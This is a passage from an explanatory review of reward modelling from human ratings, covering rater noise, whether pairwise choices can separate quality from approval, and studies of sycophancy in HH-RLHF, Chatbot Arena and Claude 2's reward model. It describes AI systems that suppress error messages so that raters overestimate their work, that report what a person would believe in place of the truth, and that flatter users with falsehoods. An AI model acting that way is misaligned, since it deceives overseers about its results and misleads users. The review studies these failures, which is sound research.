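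The percentages cover only ratings that the researchers had already selected for being unstable, so they do not mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The researchers also used judgement to classify each case. They counted all 18 unstable ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but the type of content was one of the things they considered. Numerical scores can also change when pairwise choices would not, because a person can score more generously on one day than another and still rank the answers in the same order.

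*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their pairwise choices. Ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

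Such a result has more than one explanation. Ignoring ties, raters who choose the answer they favour 80% of the time, deciding independently each time, would match their earlier choice 68% of the time. Raters who have firm views on 36% of the pairs and guess at random on the rest would also match it 68% of the time. Every choice from the first group gives some information about what the rater favours, while most choices from the second group give none.

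A rater who guesses favours neither answer, so the choice expresses neither a judgement of quality nor approval. The effect on the reward model depends on how such raters choose, and it is most damaging when they rely on some other feature of the answers, such as friendliness. Suppose half of the raters know about antibiotics and pick the correction 90% of the time, while the other half have no view. If the second half choose at random, the correction wins 70% of the choices, and its lead in score shrinks to about 0.85, from the 2.2 it would have if every rater knew about antibiotics. If the second half always pick the friendlier answer, which agrees with the user, the correction wins only 45% of the choices and scores 0.2 lower than the agreement.

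The wording of a request can change the score a rater gives it. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, about 17% of the 281 pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points.

Selecting only consistent raters would not solve the whole problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can pass every repeat test by sticking to their own meaning, but the ratings of someone who always rewards comfort do not measure accuracy.

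### When pooling ratings works

Developers can reasonably reply to worries about inconsistent raters that they don't rely on any single rating. This reply depends on the distinction that *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws between random errors, which vary unpredictably in no particular direction, and systematic errors, which repeatedly go in the same direction.

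Random error shrinks as more choices are collected. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard proof for raters drawn independently from a population. If a proportion p of the population's choices would favour an answer, the proportion among m sampled choices equals p on average, with variance p(1 − p)/m. When p is 60%, the typical error is about five percentage points with 100 choices and half a point with 10,000. A reward model can also benefit from more choices when each pair has only one rating, because it fits the same parameters to all the pairs.

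Pooled ratings can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements appear in language models' answers, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and estimated the preferences in each half separately. The reliability across halves was 0.966 when the advertisements were unlabeled and 0.975 when they were labeled, where 1 would be perfect. Individual raters can still be quite inconsistent when pooled ratings are this stable.

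Pooling raters' choices works only if the raters agree to some extent. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emotional language in generated text, raters' agreement by a standard measure was 0.014, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different raters favored different systems, so the average ranking depended on who was rating, and the scores identified no winner. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced much disagreement of this sort to format, personal taste and differing views about when a model should refuse a request, so raters who disagree are not necessarily being careless. Averaging such choices produces a compromise that may match nobody's preference. Ziegler and colleagues, quoted by Kirk and colleagues, remarked in 2019 that collecting and averaging more labels does not remove the difficulties caused by ambiguity.

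Shared errors are worse, because a larger sample only measures them more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if a fraction f of ratings come from people whose chance of picking an answer has moved by δ, the overall proportion choosing it moves by f × δ, however many ratings there are. With a fifth of ratings shifted by 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and a reward model that fits it exactly scores the favoured answer about 0.12 higher. This can happen even if the raters don't influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions produce such shifts but have not tested this, though the arithmetic holds for any cause.

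An error also matters here only if it favours one kind of answer over another. A rater who scores everything two points too high still makes the same pairwise choices. In simulations with numerical ratings, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that random noise harmed models trained on the ratings less than consistent distortions did. The most harmful distortion was raters using too narrow a range of the scale.

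Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters' scores lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and they report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But they measured consistency by how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, compared with a random selection of that person's scores. Someone who judged each prompt by its severity rather than its topic could therefore look inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of raters changes the verdict, but not which raters were right.

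On a factual question, pooling raters' choices improves accuracy if raters are more often right than wrong, and reduces it if they are more often wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, formalizes this for independent voters. If each of 101 raters has a 60% chance of picking the correction about antibiotics, the majority picks it about 98% of the time, but if a common misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, that falls to about 2%. Recruiting more raters from the same population would then make the majority even more likely to be wrong, whereas asking a few pharmacists could reveal the error.

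## Can pairwise ratings separate quality from approval?

Collecting more ratings does not remove the errors that raters share. Whether a good enough reward model could correct for those errors depends on what information the ratings contain, and we can answer much of that question with algebra before running any experiment.

### What unlimited ratings determine

If a proportion p of raters pick answer A over answer B, then with unlimited ratings and a flexible enough reward model, the loss on that pair is lowest when the predicted probability σ(d) equals p, where d is A's score minus B's. This makes d equal to log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of choosing A. If 60% of raters pick the answer that warmly agrees about antibiotics, the reward model with the lowest loss scores it about 0.4 above the answer that gives the correction. A misconception shared by raters therefore affects the score just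 as shared knowledge would.

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce every possible set of rater choices. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, then A must score 2 points above C, but raters' choices between A and C may not match that gap. Training then finds the closest fit, but it is still a fit to raters' choices.

Skalse and colleagues (2023) proved a more encouraging theorem, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates. If raters see everything relevant, and their log-odds of choosing one outcome over another are proportional to how much more valuable it is, then their choice probabilities determine the value of every outcome, up to a constant. The proof requires only that the logistic function be invertible. But the theorem assumes that only true value drives the choices. If something else also drives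 them, the same inversion recovers a mixture of true value and that other influence.

### Correctness and agreement as two weights

Imagine raters whose log-odds of choosing an answer are

2 × (difference in correctness) + 1 × (difference in agreement with the user),

where an answer gets 1 for each property it has and 0 otherwise. In a mixed pair, the correct answer is ahead by 1 in correctness and behind by 1 in agreement. Its log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so it wins 73% of the time. If raters can barely check the facts, the weight on correctness might fall to 0.5. The log-odds are then −0.5, and the correct answer wins only 38% of the time.

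| Pair | Correct answer wins if its weight is 2 | Correct answer wins if its weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer also agrees with the user; the wrong one disagrees | 95% | 82% |
| Both answers agree with the user equally | 88% | 62% |
| Mixed pair: the correct answer disagrees; the wrong one agrees | 73% | 38% |

Raters in the last column still favour correct answers when nothing else differs. A developer who looked only at the first two kinds of pair would conclude that the ratings track correctness, though rather noisily. But the reward model would learn to score the wrong answer higher in mixed pairs.

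Now suppose that every user in the training data holds true beliefs, so the correct answer is always the agreeing one. With the original raters, the log-odds are 3 for every pair. Weights of 2 on correctness and 1 on agreement fit this, but so do weights of 3 and 0, or 0 and 3. All three sets of weights predict that the correct answer wins 95% of the time on these pairs. On a mixed pair, where the correct answer disagrees with the user, they predict that it wins 73%, 95% and 5% of the time respectively. More ratings of the same kind could not show which prediction is right.

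Two qualities rarely overlap perfectly, but a strong correlation is enough to make them hard to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that grades answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices from a known formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight, then varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the two qualities tended to conflict fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem is not limited to artificial extremes. Separating the qualities is still possible, since even a correlation of 0.9 leaves some pairs in which they conflict, but these informative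 pairs are scarce.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out a complication when people rate answers to their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers, so ratings of technical answers come mostly from people who like them. The same could happen with false beliefs. A user who thinks antibiotics kill viruses is the most likely to write the prompt that produces the mixed pair, but is also the least able to judge it.

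High accuracy on held-out pairs is little assurance that a reward model has learned the intended quality. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robot tasks on choices computed from a known true reward, so there were no human misconceptions to learn. Their reward model for a robot that feeds a patient predicted 97.6% of test choices correctly, but a robot trained against it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In most training examples the spoon approached from in front of the face, and the reward model had learned to favour movement in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. Like the redness of Cotra's thneebs, the direction of movement merely accompanied success.

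### Subtracting a known bias

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers cannot use comparisons alone to estimate the size of a known bias, such as raters favouring agreement, and subtract it. The paper studies LLM judges, but the algebra is the same for human raters. Each answer has an unknown quality θ and a known feature x, such as elaborate wording. Choices depend on differences in θ + c·x, where c is the strength of the bias. Adding δ·x to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every choice probability unchanged.

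Suppose the correction about antibiotics wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1. The correction could be better by 2, with raters giving a bonus of 1 for agreement. It could also be better by 1 with no bonus, or no better at all with raters marking agreement down by 1. The two-weight example avoided this problem only because it assumed which answers were correct. In 48 sets of real comparisons, Xu and colleagues found that changing c did not affect how well the model fitted the data, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

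Statistical software will still produce a "debiased" score by making an assumption, typically that quality is unrelated to the feature being corrected for, such as answer length. The correction helps if this is roughly true, but raters may favour longer answers partly because they are more complete. In one set of tests, the correction started to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

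Comparing a plain and an elaborate version of the same content can supply the missing information, because θ stays the same while x changes, which allows c to be estimated. But someone has to decide that the two versions are equally good, and a warmer version is better if the described quality includes kindness.

### Values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a person's behaviour alone does not reveal what they value. They divide any explanation of the behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases. Every reward function fits the behaviour if combined with a suitable planner, so even someone who could predict the behaviour perfectly could not work out which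 combination is correct.

A rater who picks the response that warmly agrees with them might value accuracy but be mistaken about antibiotics. They might instead value agreement and have correctly chosen the response that offers it. Or they might dislike being agreed with but habitually choose whatever they value least.

Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations like the last one by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that whatever a person does is exactly what they value, or that the person values nothing and just happens to act that way. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a plausible set of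 values from its opposite.

The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language, although they argue that any reasonable language gives similar results.

Standard reward modelling comes close to assuming that people value whatever they do. It allows for noise, but otherwise treats the answer that more raters choose as the more valuable one. To do better, developers need assumptions about what people value or which choices count as mistakes, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Developers can't infer these from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

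Rating instructions can supply such an assumption by telling raters to judge correctness, so choosing the false answer about antibiotics counts as a mistake.

### What is true and what a person would believe

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may contain information that its raters lack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether training on human judgements would lead a model to use such information. They described a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, calculates what a camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple situations where they are confident of the answer.

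Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reports where the diamond is, based on the predictor's calculations. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in the simple training situations, so they have the same loss. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well.

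If the people who label the training situations make mistakes, the human simulator and the direct translator no longer tie. The human simulator has the lower loss because only it reproduces the mistakes. Ratings of ordinary answers contain many mistakes, so they would likewise favour a reward model that predicts raters' approval over one that measures quality.

Christiano and colleagues considered whether a preference for simplicity could favour the direct translator. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only has to connect human concepts to the predictor's. But that connection could be very complicated if the predictor represents the world in an unfamiliar way. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, for example, locating the diamond might take a longer description than imitating a person.

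The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of them into families and gives a counterexample for each family. These counterexamples describe situations where a method could fail, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. The original report describes it as plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would also answer harder ones honestly.

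### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can mislead a reward model even if they care only about quality. Lang and colleagues analysed raters who see only part of what a policy did, form beliefs about the rest, and choose according to the value they expect. Standard training on these choices gives a reward model whose score measures how good the outcome looks to the raters.

In one example, a software agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Raters see only a log. A failed CUDA installation normally leaves an error message, but the agent can suppress it. The log then doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped the installation. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not errors are suppressed. If raters mostly assume that silence means the agent skipped CUDA, a hidden failure looks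 better to them than a visible one, and the policy that scores highest suppresses the errors. In experiments with simulated raters, the policy stopped suppressing errors at exactly the level of rater suspicion that the theory predicted.

The paper defines two failures by comparing the policy that looks best to raters with the policy that is really best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy leads raters to overestimate its results more, on average, and looks better to them. Suppressing the error messages is an example.
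- **Overjustification:** the policy leads raters to underestimate its results less, but achieves less of real value. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview, one of the paper's authors compares this to a child who is cleaning the house and keeps carrying the broom past the parents while they watch television. The parents learn that the child is working, but the detour wastes time and spoils their programme.

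Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that when raters' observations are a fixed function of what happened, and no policy both is best and looks best, the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two failures. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and looks worth 8, while the policy that looks best is worth 7 and looks worth 9. A policy's apparent value minus its real value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is −2 for the best policy and 2 for the one that looks best, so raters must overestimate the second policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

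Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what raters believe. That sometimes works, but in the CUDA example a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Ratings of that log therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, even if developers know the raters' beliefs exactly. Accounting for raters' beliefs led to the best policy in three of four small tests, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

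### Why a reward model might learn quality anyway

These results assume unlimited data or describe worst cases. Real reward models have limited data and capacity, and they learn some patterns more easily than others. If correctness is a simple pattern and raters' mistakes are irregular, a reward model could learn the pattern without learning the mistakes.

Suppose raters pick the correct answer 88% of the time on nine topics out of ten, but only 12% of the time on the tenth, where they share a misconception. A reward model that can respond to correctness but not to topic would score correct answers about 1.4 higher than incorrect ones on every topic, so it would rank answers correctly even on the tenth. A more flexible model could reduce the average loss from 0.49 to 0.37 by learning the misconception as an exception. More ratings on the tenth topic would make that exception easier to learn,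 so extra data could make the reward model less accurate.

Research on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, relies on a similar idea. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual assumption that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well and the weak supervisor only has to draw this out. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that such supervision can work. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that it worked even when they kept the strong model's internal representations fixed and trained only a simple layer on top. A reward model trained by people less capable than it is at the task could benefit in the same way.

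The argument is much more convincing for scattered misconceptions than for agreement or flattery. A reward model would have to learn many separate exceptions to match raters' false beliefs about medicine, law and history. Agreement with the user is a single feature that applies to every topic, and a model can detect it by comparing the answer with the prompt, without any factual knowledge. It may well be simpler to represent than correctness. If raters reward agreement, a bias toward simple features would not stop a reward model from learning it.

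An early experiment also suggests that the quality developers intend is not always the one a model learns most readily. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, in 69 such combinations. A model trained to judge Python programming answers chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, as though it had learned to recognise good answers in general. The models did less well on more carefully designed tests. A simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. On prompts like this, the models often favoured the answer that a person tempted by money might give.

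Clymer and colleagues attribute this to a preference for text that resembles human writing on the internet. They paired clearly good answers with clearly bad ones, so rater error is an unlikely explanation. The models were from 2023, and much stronger ones may represent instruction-following more distinctly.

### Which observations would decide

The most informative test uses pairs on which most raters choose the worse answer. Testers have to establish which answer is better without relying on those raters, for instance by checking the facts. They also have to measure how the raters choose on the same pairs, because otherwise a reward model's high score for a wrong answer could reflect either the raters' approval or a surface feature.

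| Test | Reward model learned quality | Reward model learned approval | Reward model learned a surface feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs on which most raters are wrong | The correct answer scores higher | The wrong answer scores higher | The answer with the feature scores higher |
| Many more ratings from the same raters | Scores on those pairs still follow the facts | Scores move closer to raters' choices | The feature loses influence if the new pairs separate it from approval |
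| A warmer version of the same content | The score stays the same, unless warmth is part of the described quality | The score rises as much as warmth sways raters | The score can change even if raters are indifferent |

Another test would be to change who supplies the ratings. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which one strong reward model learns from a weaker model's labels and another of the same size learns from trusted labels. With human raters, developers could train one reward model on choices by people who cannot check the facts and another on choices by people who can. If the first did as well as the second on mixed pairs, it would have learned quality despite its raters' errors. If it did worse, the gap would measure how much those errors reduced its performance.

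When raters see only part of what happened, developers need to test the reward model on pairs of cases that look identical to raters but are actually different. For example, two vaults might produce the same video when only one still holds the diamond. A reward model that receives only what raters saw has to score both cases the same. Developers would need to give it the full record, including the suppressed error messages, and check whether it scores the hidden failure lower.

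## Do human raters favour answers that please them?

To test whether a reward model has learned quality or approval, we need to know how raters choose. On average, raters modestly favour agreement and also favour truth, but both preferences vary widely. Raters reject most obvious falsehoods but accept persuasive ones more often, and their preference for agreement is clear in some sets of ratings and almost absent in others.

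### Agreement and truthfulness in 15,000 choices

Sharma and colleagues made the first large measurement of whether raters favour answers that please them. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs.

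The researchers then fitted a model like the earlier two-weight example, but with one weight for each of the 23 features. Each feature counts as +1 if the first answer has more of it, −1 if the second does and 0 if they are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

All else equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs or if it was truthful. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the most predictive features when the researchers left out parts of the data, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive.

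A six-point effect raises a 50% chance to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. The measured effects are therefore much smaller than those in the two-weight example, where the invented raters had weights of 2 and 1. GPT-4's labelling mistakes probably reduced the measured effects somewhat, and the statistical method also shrinks weights toward zero. Still, no single feature appears to decide most choices in this dataset.

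Sharma and colleagues also tested mixed pairs, because a regression over all kinds of pairs cannot show directly which answer wins in a mixed pair.

### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and from a podcast about dubious health advice. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one researcher checked them. The team sorted all 266 into eight levels of difficulty according to the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker.

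The team prepared three kinds of answer:

- **Bare correction:** a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right."
- **Explained correction:** a paragraph explaining why the user is wrong.
- **Sycophantic answer:** a paragraph arguing that the user is right. To make it persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

Crowdworkers saw each prompt with the explained correction and the sycophantic answer, and picked the better one. They were not allowed to look anything up. Five people judged each pair, giving 1,330 choices in total. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

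The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, scoring the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weak evidence that the reward model favours agreement, because it comes from comparing a polished, sycophantic paragraph with a one-sentence correction, which could lose simply because it explains nothing. The researchers had also chosen the sycophantic answers because another reward model scored them highly.

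The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison but is less precise. Each level has only about 33 misconceptions, so chance could have moved the result by about 15 points in either direction. Sorting by Claude 2's beliefs also tends to put disputed or partly true claims in the hardest level, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true.

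The crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so the sycophantic answers did not flatter them. Some may have shared the misconception, and others may have found the argument convincing. Letting such raters check the facts might help, but telling them to ignore flattery would not.

### What a request for truth changed

Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model to select answers. For each misconception, they sampled 4,096 answers from a language model told to be sycophantic and kept the one with the highest score. This made the output more truthful overall, but for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still failed to refute the misconception. A perfect selector, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, would have failed on only about 25%. So in roughly half of the hardest cases, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored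 another answer higher.

The researchers then added a short exchange to the reward model's input, before the user's prompt. In it, the user asks for factual accuracy and polite correction, and the assistant agrees. The same reward model now selected more truthful answers, although it still did much worse than the perfect selector. It could evidently detect some falsehoods that its ordinary scores did not penalise enough. One explanation is that it had learned that raters care more about accuracy when the user asks for it.

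The team also tried three tests of ordinary sycophancy:

- **Feedback:** does the model praise an argument more when the user says they like it?
- **Answers:** does its accuracy change when the user hints at an answer? In one assistant, a wrong hint lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
- **Mimicry:** does it repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, even though it can identify the poet when asked?

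Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with the ordinary reward model reduced sycophancy on the answer and mimicry tests. Adding a request for truth made the results less sycophantic on all three tests. But when Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, sycophancy increased on the feedback and mimicry tests. During training against a different reward model, it increased on the feedback and answer tests and showed no clear trend on the mimicry test.

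Stronger optimisation did not have a consistent effect on sycophancy, which makes sense if agreement is only one of many features that raise the reward model's score. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' choices between answers cannot be its only source.

### Three datasets compared

Raters should prefer an answer that agrees with the user when the user is right, for example in saying that antibiotics do not treat colds. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measured separately how raters responded to valid and invalid claims.

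The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. The first dataset was HH-RLHF. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter a prompt and vote between answers from two language models. The third, Community Alignment, contains choices among four answers by people in five countries, and its creators designed it to study differences in values.

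A language model then judged whether each claim was valid and graded each answer from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation. It also flagged answers that agreed with a claim they should have corrected or qualified. Its flags matched human labels on about 92% of roughly 400 examples.

The main measure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. This margin was +10.6 points in HH-RLHF, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three.

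Margins were often largest when agreement was justified. For valid factual claims, they were +14.5 in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this pattern weakens the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter.

However, the datasets differed sharply on invalid moral claims, which include unfair judgements of other people. The margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, far above that dataset's average, and +3.4 in HH-RLHF. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons. If the Arena category were near that minimum, chance could move its margin by about 13 points in either direction, which would still leave a clear preference for agreement.

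The table uses the published percentages, leaving out ties, to compare how often raters chose each kind of answer when only one answer in the pair fitted the description.

| Dataset | The more agreeable answer | The answer that wrongly agreed with the user | The answer that wrongly challenged the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 39% |

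The pairs in which only one answer wrongly agreed are the closest these datasets have to mixed pairs. Raters chose the wrongly agreeing answer about half the time or slightly more, much more often than they would have if they had consistently judged by accuracy. They did tend to reject answers that challenged a valid claim. Training a reward model on these choices would therefore clearly discourage unwarranted disagreement, but would do little to discourage unwarranted agreement.

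Errors by the grader could explain part of this pattern. If it wrongly flags an answer that was right to agree, a rater who sensibly chose it appears to have favoured sycophancy. When the researchers tried three different graders, any two gave the same result for 71% to 78% of answers. The average margin was still positive in every dataset with each grader. Answers also differ in other ways, especially in Chatbot Arena, where they usually come from different models. A rater may have chosen a wrongly agreeing answer because it was clearer or more complete.

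Raters also preferred agreement more strongly when the user sounded defensive or wanted validation. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for agreeing with valid claims was +21.8 when the user seemed closed to criticism and +13.4 when they invited it. When users invited criticism of an invalid claim, the Arena margin was −3.5, though the margins for such claims remained positive in the other two datasets. The Arena result resembles the effect of adding a request for truth to the Claude 2 reward model's prompt.

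Higher stakes did not consistently make raters more careful. In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

### Instructions, roles and the author of the prompt

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their raters have different roles. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters may pick the answer they personally like. Community Alignment may encourage raters to think more explicitly about values.

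A vote on Chatbot Arena is closest to Coyne's authority model, because nobody gives voters a standard to apply. Suppose a user plans to punish a negligent landlord by posting bad reviews from several fake accounts. If they want encouragement and vote for the answer that gives it, they have reported their preference correctly, even if the advice is bad.

The comparison cannot show that roles caused the differences, because the datasets also contain different conversations. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples include a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Community Alignment also has many more claims about morality and about the users themselves. Its answers tied on agreeableness about 70% of the time, so raters had fewer chances to show a preference for agreeable answers. A better test would give similar raters the same pairs of answers but different instructions.

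Shapira and colleagues focus on another difference, whether raters wrote the prompts themselves. They give two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive answer may seem kinder, even to someone who does not share the user's belief, or raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own prompts should favour sycophantic answers more than strangers do, because they hold the beliefs their prompts express. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture and have not tested it.

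The effect could be large. Suppose raters compare an answer that corrects the belief that antibiotics kill viruses with one that agrees with it. Raters who hold the belief choose the correction 20% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 85% of the time. If 30% of strangers hold the belief, strangers choose the correction about 66% of the time, and a reward model trained on their ratings would score it about 0.6 above the agreeing answer. Users who wrote the prompt because they hold the belief would choose the correction only 20% of the time, and a reward model trained on their ratings would score it about 1.4 below the agreeing answer.

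The large Arena margin on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, since Arena users rate answers to their own prompts. But the average margin was slightly higher in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in too many ways for either comparison to be conclusive. If the conjecture is right, the crowdworkers in the misconception experiment, who judged answers to other people's prompts, would favour sycophantic answers less than users rating their own conversations do.

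### Length, tone and confidence

Answers can also please people without agreeing with them. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured the effect of style on the site's votes. The usual ranking gives each language model a strength and predicts votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. They added terms for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists:

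log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ · (difference in style).

They divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as hardly longer than one of 500, but an answer of 40 counts as much longer than one of 20. The weight γ measures how strongly this relative difference predicts votes.

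Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Users had apparently voted for some models partly because of how those models presented their answers.

This method can estimate γ because the same model's answers vary in length, so the regression can compare how often the model wins with longer and shorter answers. It cannot show whether users like length itself because, as Li and colleagues point out, working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

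Chatbot Arena later added tone and the number of emojis to the analysis. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Positive tone still had a strong effect when the regression left out formatting. Adjusting for style and tone lowered the expressive models Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental in the ranking and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

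Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. If a user writes "Roast me", harshness is part of what makes the answer good. The percentages for positive tone also come from comparing answers that differ in more than tone, so a cheerful answer may win because it is better in other respects. We cannot tell from these votes alone whether warmth merely wins approval, is a sign of quality or is part of the quality users wanted.

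*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers stronger evidence about confident tone because it reports an experiment that varied how assertive the answers were. Raters preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness also affected how many factual errors they reported. A confident tone can therefore influence ratings even when raters are asked only about accuracy, because it changes how accurate the answer seems to them.

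The same study found that people gave too little weight to factuality and inconsistencies in their overall preference scores. Raters can notice and report an error but still give it less weight than a developer would want.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about quarrels, with 2,405 participants. It also found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

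An earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two of the designs in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which users of an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either sided with the narrator or followed the forum's verdict, and gave their reactions from the narrator's point of view. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

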